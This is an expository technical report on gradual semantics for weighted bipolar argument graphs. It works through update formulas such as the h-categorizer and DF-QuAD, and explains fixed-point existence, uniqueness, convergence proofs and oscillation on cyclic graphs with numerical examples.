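# Convergence and fixed points of gradual semantics on cyclic argument graphs

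## What is a graded verdict, and why do cycles make it hard to define?

Formal argumentation, a branch of artificial intelligence research, represents a dispute as a graph whose nodes are arguments. Each directed edge is either an attack, which counts against the target argument, or a support, which counts in its favour. Phan Minh Dung's 1995 theory, the starting point for most later work, has only attacks and identifies sets of arguments that a person can accept together. A *gradual semantics* instead gives each argument a number, its graded verdict, which in this report is always between 0 (full rejection) and 1 (full acceptance).

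Every argument in such a graph carries two numbers. Its *initial weight* is how credible it is before anybody looks at the other arguments. Potyka (2018), in *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)*, suggests taking it from the reputation of a source, from the source's past success rate, or from the number of likes on social media. Its *strength* is how credible it is once its attackers and supporters count too. A gradual semantics is a rule for getting from the weights and edges to the strengths. (Many papers write "base score" for the weight and "acceptability degree" for the strength, and call the weighted graph a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework.)

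Suppose three housemates disagree about a window that somebody left open overnight. Ann says she shut it at eleven. Ben says he walked past at midnight and it was open, which attacks Ann's account. Cara says Ben was asleep by ten, which attacks Ben's. A neighbour who heard the window close at eleven would support Ann's account, but we can leave the neighbour out for now. Ann's account has an initial weight of 0.8, Ben's 0.6 and Cara's 0.5. How much of Ann's 0.8 should remain, given these attacks?

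### The five update formulas

An argument's *parents* are its attackers and supporters. An *update function* recomputes every argument's strength from the current strengths of its parents. Mossakowski and Neuhaus (2018), in *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs*, showed that the semantics of this kind in the literature all compute the update in two steps. *Aggregation* combines the parents' strengths into one number $A_i$ for argument $i$. *Influence* then raises the initial weight $w_i$ if $A_i$ is positive, lowers it if $A_i$ is negative, and leaves it unchanged if $A_i$ is zero. An argument without parents therefore keeps its initial weight. Every update starts from the initial weight, so a second update does not add another penalty to the first.

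The weighted *h-categorizer* handles attacks only. With $s_j$ for the current strength of argument $j$, the new strength of argument $i$ is

$$\frac{w_i}{1+\sum_{j\in \mathrm{Att}(i)} s_j},$$

where $\mathrm{Att}(i)$ is the set of attackers of $i$. One attacker at full strength halves the weight, and two cut it to a third.

*DF-QuAD* (short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate) aggregates by multiplication. With $\mathrm{Sup}(i)$ for the set of supporters,

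$$A_i=\prod_{j\in \mathrm{Att}(i)}(1-s_j)-\prod_{j\in \mathrm{Sup}(i)}(1-s_j),$$

and an empty product equals 1. The new strength is $w_i+w_iA_i$ if $A_i\le 0$ and $w_i+(1-w_i)A_i$ if $A_i>0$. With a single attacker and no supporters this comes down to $w_i(1-s_j)$, which makes DF-QuAD the easiest of the five to work by hand.

The other three share a plainer aggregate, the sum of the supporters' strengths minus the sum of the attackers':

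$$A_i=\sum_{j\in \mathrm{Sup}(i)}s_j-\sum_{j\in \mathrm{Att}(i)}s_j.$$

They differ in the influence step. The *Euler-based* semantics returns

$$1-\frac{1-w_i^2}{1+w_i\,e^{A_i}},$$

which never falls below $w_i^2$, so no number of attackers can push Ann's 0.8 under 0.64. The *quadratic energy* semantics first computes $h=A_i^2/(1+A_i^2)$ and then returns $w_i-w_ih$ for a negative aggregate and $w_i+(1-w_i)h$ for a positive one. Small aggregates have very little effect under it, because of the square.

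The *MLP-based* semantics comes from Potyka (2020), in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*. It copies the arithmetic of a multilayer perceptron, a simple layered neural network:

$$\frac{1}{1+\frac{1-w_i}{w_i}\,e^{-A_i}}.$$

The formula converts the weight to log-odds, adds the aggregate, and converts the result back. Potyka also lets each edge have a weight that multiplies the parent's strength in the sum. The expression is undefined at $w_i=0$, so he uses the limits, which keep an argument with weight 0 at 0 and one with weight 1 at 1.

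These formulas can give very different results even on tiny graphs. In *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) score a toy debate about AI and jobs. The central claim, that the effect on employment remains uncertain, has weight 0.5. It has one attacker of weight 0.9 (automation will cause massive job losses) and two supporters of weights 0.1 and 0.2, so the sum aggregate is −0.6. The table gives the central claim's strength under each formula, then the results for a claim of weight 1 with one attacker of strength 1, and finally those for Ann.

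| Semantics | Jobs debate | Weight 1, one attacker of strength 1 | Ann's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| h-categorizer | (attacks only) | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| DF-QuAD | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Euler-based | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| MLP-based | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

One entry, for the MLP-based semantics in the jobs debate, differs from the 0.62 that Alfano and colleagues print. Their stated formula gives 0.35, and under it any claim that starts at 0.5 and has a negative aggregate must end below 0.5. They are right that the middle column is odd, since a maximal attack leaves a claim of weight 1 unchanged under two of the formulas and reduces it to 0 under a third. A strength of 0.56 therefore means little unless one knows which formula produced it. The formulas disagree because they are designed differently, but each still gives exactly one answer on each of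 these graphs.

### Why one pass is enough without cycles

Under DF-QuAD, each argument's strength in the window dispute can be found with one calculation. Nobody attacks Cara, so her strength is her weight, 0.5. Ben's only parent is Cara, so his strength is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3. Ann's only parent is Ben, so hers is 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.56.

This works because the calculation follows a *topological order*, which lists the arguments so that every edge runs from an earlier one to a later one. All of an argument's parents therefore have their final strengths before the calculation reaches it. Such an order exists exactly when the graph has no cycle.

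The usual definition of a semantics starts all arguments at their initial weights and updates them simultaneously in rounds, without using this order. From (Ann, Ben, Cara) = (0.8, 0.6, 0.5), the first round gives (0.32, 0.3, 0.5). Ann's value is too low because her update used Ben's initial weight, which Cara's objection had not yet reduced. The second round gives (0.56, 0.3, 0.5), and every later round gives the same values.

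Potyka proves in the 2018 report that the two procedures always agree on acyclic graphs, by induction along the topological order. The first argument has no parents, so its strength equals its weight in every round. Once the first $k-1$ arguments have stopped changing, argument $k$ gets the same input in every later round, because all its parents are among them, and so its strength stays the same too. All $n$ arguments therefore stop changing after at most $n$ rounds. Mossakowski and Neuhaus use the same idea to sharpen this bound, showing that an argument stops changing after as many rounds as there are edges on the longest path into it, which is two for Ann. The one-pass version takes time proportional to the size of the graph, provided that the aggregation and influence steps also run in linear time.

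The starting values also don't affect the final values. If all three housemates start at 0.99, Cara's value returns to 0.5 after one round of updates, Ben's is correct after two, and Ann's is correct after three.

### What changes when the chain closes

Now let Ann add that Cara was away that night. Her account has become an attack on Cara's, and the chain is a ring: Cara attacks Ben, Ben attacks Ann, Ann attacks Cara. No topological order exists any more. Ann's strength depends on Ben's, Ben's on Cara's, and Cara's on Ann's, so there is no argument to compute first. What remains is a set of simultaneous equations. With $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the three strengths, DF-QuAD gives

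$$a=0.8(1-b),\qquad b=0.6(1-c),\qquad c=0.5(1-a).$$

We can solve this case by substitution. The last two equations give $b=0.3+0.3a$. The first then becomes $a=0.56-0.24a$, so $a\approx0.452$, $b\approx0.435$ and $c\approx0.274$. These three values form a *fixed point*, meaning that the update function leaves them unchanged.

The h-categorizer gives the quadratic $1.6a^2+1.3a-1.2=0$ for the same ring. One root is about 0.550 and the other is negative, so only the first can be a strength. An even smaller cycle is an argument that attacks itself. *Analytical Solutions for the Inverse Problem within Gradual Semantics* (Oren, Yun and colleagues, 2022) has one in its running example, with weight 0.39. Its h-categorizer equation is $s=0.39/(1+s)$, and the solution in the allowed range is exactly 0.3. Larger rings under the Euler-based or MLP-based formulas put exponentials inside exponentials,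 so they can't be solved by hand.

We can also try updating the strengths repeatedly, as before. For the ring under DF-QuAD, Ann's strength runs 0.8, 0.32, 0.56, 0.368, 0.483, 0.426, 0.472, alternating above and below 0.452 as it gets closer. It never reaches that value exactly, but every three rounds multiply the remaining error by −0.24, which is minus the product of the three weights. The method works here, but it may not work with other weights.

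### Four questions about a cyclic graph

It is tempting to ask whether a semantics "works" on a cyclic graph and leave it there. At least four separate questions hide in that one:

1. Existence: does the update function have a fixed point at all?
2. Uniqueness: does it have only one?
3. Convergence: does repeated updating from the initial weights approach a fixed point?
4. Dependence on the start: would updating from other values end somewhere else?

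Existence is the easiest of these questions. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem of 1911, every continuous function that maps a closed, bounded, convex region of $n$-dimensional space into itself has at least one fixed point. (A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) The proof is short in one dimension. If $F$ is a continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself, then $F(x)-x$ is at least 0 at $x=0$ and at most 0 at $x=1$, so it must equal 0 somewhere in the interval. The proof is hard in higher dimensions, but the theorem is still easy to apply.

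For an argument graph, the region is the cube $[0,1]^n$, with one coordinate for each argument's strength. *Encoding argumentation frameworks with set attackers to propositional logic systems* (2025) checks each condition of Brouwer's theorem. The cube is closed and bounded, and it is convex because a weighted average of two numbers between 0 and 1 is also between 0 and 1. The update function must be continuous and return numbers in the same range, and all five formulas meet both requirements. Continuity needs checking only at $A_i=0$ in DF-QuAD and quadratic energy, where both branches give $w_i$, and at the special weights in the MLP-based formula, where the conventions keep it continuous. Gabbay (2012), in *The Equational Approach to CF2 Semantics*, states the general result for any continuous system of equations on an argument graph, and researchers still use it. *Evidential-Based Higher-Order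 Set Argumentation Framework* (2026) applies Brouwer's theorem in the same way to graphs in which whole sets of arguments attack or support jointly.

Restricting strengths to the cube rules out equations with no solution. Mossakowski and Neuhaus discuss a linear semantics in which strengths can be any real number, and point out that its equations may have no solution or more than one. In the smallest example, an argument supports itself, and its new strength is its weight plus its supporter's strength, with no damping. The equation is then $s=w+s$, which has no solution for $w=0.5$ and is satisfied by every $s$ for $w=0$.

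But Brouwer's theorem gives "only existence, without uniqueness or stability", as described in *Economic Networks* (2022), a textbook that uses the theorem for other purposes. It also gives no method for finding the fixed point. The difficulties with cyclic graphs therefore all concern the other three questions, and small examples are enough to distinguish them.

A ring of four attacks can have more than one fixed point. Gabbay works with the equation $s_i=\prod_{j\in \mathrm{Att}(i)}(1-s_j)$, which is DF-QuAD with every weight equal to 1 and no supports. On this ring, the equation only requires the strengths of neighbouring arguments to add up to 1, which makes opposite arguments equally strong. The strengths $x, 1-x, x, 1-x$ are therefore a fixed point for any $x$ between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many.

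A unique fixed point does not guarantee convergence. A ring of three under the same equation has only one fixed point, with all three strengths at 1/2, but updating from the initial weights alternates between all ones and all zeros. Starting close to the fixed point doesn't help, since 0.51 everywhere becomes 0.49 everywhere and then 0.51 again. *Equilibrium States in Numerical Argumentation Networks* (2014) gives an ecological example of the same problem. Newton's method, a standard equation solver, finds the solution in which all three quantities are zero, while plain iteration finds none and in general fails even when it starts very near a solution.

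Convergence does not guarantee a unique fixed point either. Suppose a single argument with initial weight 0 supports itself under DF-QuAD. If its current strength is $s$, the aggregate is $1-(1-s)=s$ and the new strength is $0+(1-0)s=s$, so every possible strength is a fixed point. Updating from the initial weight converges immediately to 0, and updating from 0.7 converges immediately to 0.7. Someone who ran only the standard procedure, which starts from the initial weight, would get 0 and not see that this result came entirely from the starting value. This matters in practice whenever a program reuses the old strengths as starting values after a new argument is added.

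If updating reaches the same limit from every start, the fixed point is unique, because updating from a second fixed point would never leave it. Oren and colleagues prove that the h-categorizer has a single fixed point on any graph of attacks, cyclic or not, and that updating reaches it from every start. None of the other four formulas has such a guarantee for every graph.

### Why a strength may be undefined

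Since fixed points always exist on the cube, one could define the strengths as a fixed point and ignore updating. Gabbay's equational approach does roughly this, accepting any solution of the equations. For one choice of equation, in which an argument's strength is 1 minus that of its strongest attacker, the solutions correspond exactly to the sets of acceptable arguments in Dung's theory. Having several solutions is an advantage there, since Dung's theory also allows several acceptable sets for one dispute. It is less attractive for somebody who wants one number per argument, because an argument in the ring of four can have any strength between 0 and 1.

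Mainstream work on gradual semantics defines the arguments' strengths as the limit of repeated updates starting from the initial weights. If $s^{(k)}$ is the list of strengths after $k$ rounds and $F$ is the update function, the verdict is the limit of $s^{(k)}$ as $k$ grows. Such a limit is always a fixed point. If $s^{(k)}$ approaches $s^*$, then $F(s^{(k)})$ approaches $F(s^*)$, because $F$ is continuous. Since $F(s^{(k)})$ is $s^{(k+1)}$, which also approaches $s^*$, it follows that $F(s^*)=s^*$. Mossakowski and Neuhaus grant that the equations may have solutions even when the updates don't converge, but those solutions may be hard to compute, whereas convergence gives at most one answer and a way to compute it.

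However, sometimes there is no limit. Authors therefore define a semantics as a *partial function*, one that may have no value for some inputs, and write ⊥ for "undefined". Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026) still define it this way in *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, because updating can fail to converge on cyclic graphs. An undefined strength is different from a strength of 0.5, which is a verdict that a program can compare with 0.4.

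The definitions differ on how much of a graph is left undefined when some strengths fail to converge. In the 2018 report, Potyka assigns a graph either a complete list of strengths or ⊥. In the 2020 paper, Potyka decides argument by argument whether a strength is defined. Suppose a graph contains the alternating ring of three and a separate argument of weight 0.7 with no parents. The earlier definition leaves the whole graph undefined, while the later one leaves only the ring's arguments undefined and gives the separate argument a strength of 0.7. The later convention seems more sensible for large graphs, where one non-convergent cycle would otherwise leave every argument without a verdict.

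Another option is to ban cycles. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (2025) defines its main class of semantics on acyclic graphs, where convergence is certain. Kampik, Potyka and colleagues (2024), in *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, make the same restriction because in many applications the arguments have a clear hierarchy or an order in time. That is reasonable for something like a product review, where comments affect the overall rating but the rating does not affect the comments. It fits badly where the claims are rivals. Potyka's own introductory example is a decision about a company's stock, with one argument for buying and one for selling. Since confidence in either should lower confidence in the other, he has them attack each other, which already creates a cycle.

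## What happens when two claims attack each other?

The arguments for buying and selling a stock form the smallest cycle that involves more than one argument. Vesic and Doder (2024), in *An Introduction to Computational Argumentation Semantics (4/5)*, write out the equations of such a cycle under the h-categorizer, with both initial weights at 1:

$$x=\frac{1}{1+y},\qquad y=\frac{1}{1+x}.$$

Clearing the fractions in the two equations gives $x+xy=1$ and $y+xy=1$, and subtracting one from the other gives $x=y$. Substituting $x$ for $y$ gives $x^2+x=1$, whose only positive root is $(\sqrt5-1)/2\approx0.618$.

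Repeated updating converges to the same value, about 0.618. Starting from the initial weights, both strengths go through 1, 0.5, 0.667, 0.6, 0.625 and 0.615, which are ratios of neighbouring Fibonacci numbers (1/1, 1/2, 2/3, 3/5, 5/8, 8/13). The values alternate above and below 0.618, and each error is eventually about 0.38 times the size of the previous one.

The subtraction trick also works when the weights differ. If $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of "buy" and "sell", the equations become $a+ab=w_a$ and $b+ab=w_b$. Each claim loses the same amount, $ab$, so the gap between them doesn't change: $a-b=w_a-w_b$. If "buy" starts at 0.9 and "sell" at 0.6, they end at 0.661 and 0.361.

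### The same cycle under all five formulas

The other formulas need different equations. Quadratic energy, for instance, simplifies to $s=w/(1+s^2)$ when the two weights are equal, and the Euler-based and MLP-based equations have no solution in closed form. Anyone with a calculator can still find the strengths by updating, since all five formulas converge at the weights below. The middle column gives the share of the error that remains after each round once the strengths are close to the fixed point. (It is the slope of the update function there, without its minus sign.)

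| Semantics | Both weights 0.9 | Error left per round | "Buy" 0.9, "sell" 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h-categorizer | 0.572 | 36% | 0.661 and 0.361 |
| DF-QuAD | 0.474 | 90% | 0.783 and 0.130 |
| Euler-based | 0.862 | 4% | 0.878 and 0.488 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.639 | 58% | 0.792 and 0.369 |
| MLP-based | 0.802 | 16% | 0.859 and 0.388 |

With equal weights, DF-QuAD is the only formula that puts both claims below one half. It always keeps the sum of two rivals' strengths at 1 or less, because $a=w_a(1-b)$ can't exceed $1-b$. Strengths aren't probabilities, and the definition of a gradual semantics doesn't require this bound. But someone who thinks of "buy" and "sell" as exclusive options may find it attractive, and may find the Euler-based result far too lenient, since two opposed claims with initial weights of 0.9 each end up with a strength of 0.862.

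Formulas that react more strongly to an attacker tend to converge more slowly. At these weights, the Euler-based update hardly depends on the opponent's strength, so little of any error in that strength carries over to the next round. Under DF-QuAD, 90% of the error carries over, with its sign reversed.

### Two certain claims under DF-QuAD

With one attacker and no supporters, DF-QuAD multiplies the weight by 1 minus the opponent's strength. Solving the two equations together gives

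$$a=\frac{w_a(1-w_b)}{1-w_aw_b},\qquad b=\frac{w_b(1-w_a)}{1-w_aw_b}.$$

The denominator is zero when both weights are 1. Both equations then reduce to $a+b=1$, so every way of dividing 1 between the claims is a fixed point. Updating from (1, 1) leads to (0, 0) and back again for ever, so the verdict is undefined. More generally, $(p,q)$ goes to $(1-q,1-p)$ and then back to $(p,q)$, so updating settles only if it starts at a fixed point.

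When two claims attack each other, DF-QuAD's updates converge as long as at least one weight is below 1, because every two rounds multiply the error by $w_aw_b$. *The Inverse Problem for Argumentation Gradual Semantics* (2022) leaves DF-QuAD out of its comparison on the ground that it suits only acyclic graphs, which is a sensible precaution in general but too strict for this cycle.

Convergence can be very slow, however. With both weights at 0.9, the strengths take 58 rounds to get within 0.001 of the fixed point. At 0.99 they take 617, and at 0.999 about 6,200. If both weights are 0.99 and a programmer sets a limit of 100 rounds, the program will report a strength of 0.678 for both claims. With a limit of 101 rounds, it would report 0.319. The correct strength is 0.497 for each.

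A second difficulty remains even with unlimited computing time. From the solution above, the gap between the two strengths is

$$a-b=\frac{w_a-w_b}{1-w_aw_b},$$

so DF-QuAD magnifies small differences between confident claims. Weights of 0.99 and 0.98 lead to strengths of 0.664 and 0.329. Swap the two weights and the verdict swaps with them. Hardly anybody could defend the second decimal place of an estimated weight, yet here it decides which claim wins by two to one. The h-categorizer would leave the gap at 0.01.

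Weights this high can easily arise from votes. Vesic and Doder describe Leite and Martins's social argumentation framework of 2011, which has the same one-attacker formula as DF-QuAD and sets an argument's weight to $v^+/(v^++v^-+\epsilon)$, where $v^+$ and $v^-$ count the votes for and against. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps every weight below 1, so two claims can never flip between (1, 1) and (0, 0). But with $\epsilon=1$, a claim with 99 votes in favour and none against has a weight of 0.99, and two such rivals need the 617 rounds. (With several attackers on each side, product formulas can have more than one fixed point even at weights below 1.)

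### Why the h-categorizer always converges

The fact that an attack lowers its target guarantees a unique fixed point for a single number, but not in general. *Graduality in Argumentation* (2011) gives a short proof that a non-increasing function $g$ has at most one fixed point. If $\alpha>\beta$ were both fixed, then $g(\alpha)\le g(\beta)$, so $\alpha\le\beta$, a contradiction. Two rivals with equal weights therefore have only one fixed point at which they are equally strong.

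DF-QuAD at weight 1 shows why this isn't enough. Its only equal fixed point is 0.5 and 0.5, but it has infinitely many unequal ones. Finding those requires following the strength of "buy" through two attacks, to "sell" and back. Applying two decreasing functions in a row gives an increasing function, which can have any number of fixed points. A proof for the h-categorizer therefore needs some further property of its formula.

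*Argument Ranking with Categoriser Function* (Pu, Luo and colleagues, 2014) gives a proof for graphs where every weight is 1. *Abstract Weighted Based Gradual Semantics in Argumentation Theory* (Libman, Oren and Yun, 2024) extends it to other weights and many other formulas. Both papers track a ratio from round to round. The proof below compares the limits directly, which is a little shorter.

Let $F$ be the h-categorizer's update function, where $s\le t$ means that no entry in the list of strengths $s$ is larger than the matching entry in $t$. The function $F$ *reverses order*, meaning that $s\le t$ implies $F(t)\le F(s)$, because stronger attackers give the argument they attack a larger denominator.

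Updating starts from the initial weights, $s^{(0)}=w$. Denominators are at least 1, so no strength ever exceeds its initial weight, and in particular $s^{(2)}\le s^{(0)}$. Applying $F$ to both sides gives $s^{(3)}\ge s^{(1)}$, applying it again gives $s^{(4)}\le s^{(2)}$, and so on. Starting instead from $s^{(1)}\le s^{(0)}$, the same procedure shows that each odd round lies below the even rounds next to it. Altogether,

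$$s^{(1)}\le s^{(3)}\le s^{(5)}\le\dots\le s^{(4)}\le s^{(2)}\le s^{(0)}.$$

The even rounds fall towards a limit $u$ and the odd rounds rise towards a limit $l$, with $l\le u$. Since $F$ is continuous, $F(u)=l$ and $F(l)=u$. If $l=u$, the strengths converge. Otherwise they eventually alternate between values near $u$ and values near $l$.

The argument so far also applies to DF-QuAD on a graph of attacks, where two claims with base score 1 that attack each other have $u=(1,1)$ and $l=(0,0)$. For the h-categorizer, the 1 in the denominator makes $u$ and $l$ equal.

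Set aside any arguments of weight 0, whose strength is always 0. The others have positive limits. Let $r$ be the smallest value of the ratio $l_i/u_i$ among them, and let $i$ now be an argument with that ratio. Write $U$ for the sum of $u_j$ over the attackers of $i$, and $L$ for the sum of $l_j$. No attacker has a ratio below $r$, so $L\ge rU$, and

$$r=\frac{l_i}{u_i}=\frac{w_i/(1+U)}{w_i/(1+L)}=\frac{1+L}{1+U}\ge\frac{1+rU}{1+U}.$$

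Multiplying by $1+U$ gives $r+rU\ge1+rU$, so $r\ge1$. But $r\le1$ because $l\le u$. Hence $r=1$, so the limits coincide and the updates converge.

For example, suppose the attackers' upper limits add up to 1 and their lower limits to 0.8. The target's denominator then varies between 2 and 1.8, so the ratio of its lower limit to its upper limit is 0.9, compared with 0.8 for the attackers. The gap between the target's limits is always proportionally narrower than the gap between its attackers' limits. Around a cycle, each argument's gap would have to be narrower than the one before, so an argument's gap would have to be narrower than itself, which is impossible unless there is no gap.

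The starting point doesn't matter either. After one round, any list of strengths lies below $w$. After two rounds it lies between $s^{(1)}$ and $s^{(0)}$, after three between $s^{(1)}$ and $s^{(2)}$, and after four between $s^{(3)}$ and $s^{(2)}$. These bounds approach the same limit, so the strengths converge to it from any starting point, and the fixed point is unique.

### Speed, and what the ranking is worth

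The proof also bounds the speed of convergence. Libman and colleagues show that the shortfall $1-r$, now measured between an upper and a lower round, is multiplied by at most $M/(1+M)$ every two rounds, where $M$ is the largest possible total attack on any argument. For two mutually attacking claims, $M$ is 1, so the shortfall at least halves every two rounds. When both weights are 1, the error eventually shrinks to about 15% of its size every two rounds, so the bound is conservative. With nine full-strength attackers, the bound guarantees only a reduction to 90%.

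The calculation can also safely stop once no strength changes by more than 0.001 between rounds. The true strengths always lie between the values from two successive rounds, so none can then be wrong by more than 0.001. The algorithm that Pu and colleagues propose stops in this way. Stopping after a fixed number of rounds does not guarantee this accuracy, as the DF-QuAD example with 100 rounds showed.

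Pu and colleagues run the algorithm on five arguments of weight 1, two of which attack themselves as well as others. The strengths converge to 0.72, 0.43, 1.00, 0.40 and 0.51. After the first round, the second argument (0.25) is weaker than the fourth (0.33), but from the second round on it is stronger. Stopping too early can therefore give the wrong ranking as well as imprecise strengths.

Convergence does not guarantee a good ranking. *Extension-ranking Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (2025) accepts the result of Pu and colleagues but objects that the h-categorizer need not agree with Dung's theory about which arguments are acceptable. The two can disagree even on a small acyclic graph. Let three arguments attack a claim, and let a different unattacked argument attack each of the three, with all weights at 1. Dung's theory rejects the three attackers and accepts the claim. The h-categorizer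 gives each attacker 1/2 and the claim 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4, so it ranks the claim below the attackers that Dung's theory rejects.

### Other formulas with the same guarantee

The weighted h-categorizer itself comes from a 2017 paper by Amgoud, Ben-Naim and colleagues, which also introduced two relatives. The *max-based* semantics counts only the strongest attacker:

$$\frac{w_i}{1+\max_{j\in\mathrm{Att}(i)}s_j}.$$

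The *card-based* semantics gives priority to the number of attackers. If $n_i$ attackers of $i$ have a positive weight and $\bar s_i$ is their average strength, the new strength of $i$ is $w_i/(1+n_i+\bar s_i)$. On the two-claim cycle with both weights at 0.9, the card-based strength is 0.378, much lower than the max-based strength, which is again 0.572 because each claim has only one attacker. Libman and colleagues credit the convergence proofs for all three semantics to *Evaluation of argument strength in attack graphs* (Amgoud, Doder and Vesic, 2021).

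All three have the form $c_i/(1+f_i(s))$, where $c_i$ is a constant between 0 and 1 and $f_i$ measures the total attack. Libman and colleagues prove that every formula of this form has one fixed point, and reaches it from every start, if $f_i$ is

- bounded and never negative;
- increasing, so that a stronger attacker never reduces the total attack;
- homogeneous, so that halving every strength halves the total attack.

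The reversal of order follows from the increasing condition, and the step from $L\ge rU$ to the final inequality follows from homogeneity. Sums, maxima and geometric means of the attackers' strengths satisfy both conditions, as do weighted sums of these.

An earlier version by Oren and colleagues fixes $c_i$ at the initial weight and lists the card-based semantics among its examples. That can't be quite right, because the count $n_i$ in the denominator doesn't halve when the strengths do. The 2024 version can include the card-based semantics. Dividing the numerator and denominator by $1+n_i$ gives $c_i=w_i/(1+n_i)$ and $f_i=\bar s_i/(1+n_i)$, and this $f_i$ is homogeneous.

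Vesic and Doder present a family of a different kind, in which the influence step needn't be a fraction and each attack can have a weight of its own. If $f(w,x)$ is the strength of an argument with weight $w$ under a total attack $x$, their main condition is

$$\lambda f(w,\lambda x)<f(w,x)\quad\text{for every }\lambda<1.$$

In words, reducing the attack to a fraction $\lambda$ of its size must raise the strength by a factor of less than $1/\lambda$. They also require that reducing every attacker's strength to that fraction leaves at least the same fraction of the total attack, along with some continuity and common-sense conditions (for example, an attacker of strength 0 has no effect). This is just what the ratio argument needs, so it gives a quick test for other formulas with a positive weight:

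- $w/(1+x)$, the h-categorizer's influence step, passes for every $x$.
- $we^{-x}$ passes as long as the total attack is at most 1. Vesic and Doder use it with the strongest attacker only, which keeps $x$ in that range.
- $w/(1+x^2)$, which is quadratic energy with attacks only, also passes up to a total attack of 1 and fails beyond it.
- $w(1-x)$, the DF-QuAD formula for a single attacker, fails as soon as $x$ exceeds 1/2.

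If a formula fails the test, this proof no longer shows that its updates converge. They may still converge, as DF-QuAD's do on two claims of weight 0.99.

Attack weights are useful when two claims conflict only partly. If "buy" and "sell" both start at 0.9 and each attack has weight 0.5, the h-categorizer equation becomes $s=0.9/(1+0.5s)$, and both end at 0.673 instead of the 0.572 they reach when each attack has weight 1. *Ranking-Based Semantics for Sets of Attacking Arguments* extends the h-categorizer to arguments that attack jointly, as when two premises undermine a claim only in combination, and proves that it converges on every such graph.

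The initial weights determine a unique set of final strengths, and the strengths also determine the weights. Rearranging the h-categorizer's equation gives $w_i=s_i(1+\sum_j s_j)$, with the sum over the attackers of $i$. Oren and colleagues prove that small changes in the weights produce only small changes in the strengths, and vice versa. We can also use the equation to check whether proposed final strengths are possible. "Buy" and "sell" can both end at 0.6 only if each has an initial weight of 0.96. To both end at 0.7, each would need a weight of 1.19, which exceeds the maximum of 1. Two claims that attack each other can never both end above 0.618, whatever their initial weights.

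All of these results require a graph without supports. A stronger supporter raises its target, so with supports the update function no longer reverses order, and the even and odd rounds need not approach each other. Mossakowski and Neuhaus extended the h-categorizer with a matching fraction for positive aggregates and found that it still converges on graphs with only attacks or only supports, but can fail to converge on graphs that mix the two.

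## Why does repeated updating sometimes oscillate without end?

Two arguments are enough to keep the extended h-categorizer from converging. Mossakowski and Neuhaus take an argument $a$ of weight 3/4 and an argument $b$ of weight 1/4. Each attacks itself and supports the other, though the self-attacks turn out not to matter, as shown further down. The aggregate is $b-a$ for $a$ and $a-b$ for $b$. For an argument of weight $w$, the extended formula still returns $w/(1+|A|)$ when the aggregate $A$ is negative, and $(w+A)/(1+A)$ when $A$ is positive.

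In the first round, $a$ has an aggregate of −1/2 and falls to (3/4)/(3/2) = 1/2, while $b$ has an aggregate of +1/2 and rises to (1/4 + 1/2)/(3/2) = 1/2. The strengths are now equal, so both aggregates are zero and the second round returns $a$ and $b$ to their initial weights, 3/4 and 1/4. The third round gives 1/2 and 1/2 again, and the cycle repeats forever.

The same oscillation occurs with any two different weights $v>w$, not just 3/4 and 1/4. After one round, both arguments have strength $v/(1+v-w)$, and the next round returns them to their starting values. A fixed point exists, at about (0.612, 0.388) for the weights 3/4 and 1/4, but each update overshoots it. *Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs* (2016), an earlier paper by the same two authors, had left open whether such semantics for mixed graphs converge. This example shows that the extended h-categorizer does not always converge.

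### How an overshoot grows

The same pair behaves more dramatically under DF-QuAD. With one attacker and one supporter each, the products reduce to the same aggregates, $b-a$ and $a-b$. Potyka plots the case with weights 0.9 and 0.1 under DF-QuAD and quadratic energy, and finds that both end up jumping between two states. The numbers are easy to reproduce:

| Round | DF-QuAD ($a$, $b$) | Quadratic energy ($a$, $b$) |
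|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900, 0.100 | 0.900, 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.180, 0.820 | 0.549, 0.451 |
| 2 | 0.964, 0.036 | 0.892, 0.108 |
| 3 | 0.065, 0.935 | 0.558, 0.442 |
| 4 | 0.987, 0.013 | 0.888, 0.112 |
| Later even rounds approach | 1, 0 | 0.885, 0.115 |
| Later odd rounds approach | 0, 1 | 0.565, 0.435 |

At the start, $a$ has a strong attacker (itself) and a weak supporter, so its strength should fall. For $b$ the reverse is true, so its strength should rise. But both arguments are updated at once, using strengths that are about to change, so $a$ falls much too far and $b$ rises much too far. In the next round, $a$ has a weak attacker and a strong supporter, so its strength rises sharply again.

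DF-QuAD has a fixed point here. The strengths add up to 1 after any round, so we can put $b=1-a$, and as long as $a$ is at least 1/2 its new strength is

$$0.9\,(1+b-a)=1.8\,(1-a).$$

Setting this equal to $a$ gives $a=1.8/2.8\approx0.643$ and $b\approx0.357$. The slope of the update is −1.8, so each round multiplies any error by 1.8 and reverses its sign. Suppose $a$ is 0.01 too high and $b$ is 0.01 too low. Then the attack on $a$ is 0.01 too strong and its support is 0.01 too weak. Each of these errors lowers the next value of $a$ by 0.009, so $a$ ends the round 0.018 too low.

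Starting near the fixed point therefore only delays the large oscillations. From (0.65, 0.35), the strength of $a$ runs 0.63, 0.666, 0.601, 0.718, 0.508, 0.886, and then the large oscillations begin. When two claims of weight 0.9 only attack each other, each update passes on 90% of an error, so errors shrink toward zero. Here every argument has two parents whose effects add up, so errors grow. Potyka also divides the effect of the aggregate by 1.9, which reduces the slope to about −0.95, and the updates then converge.

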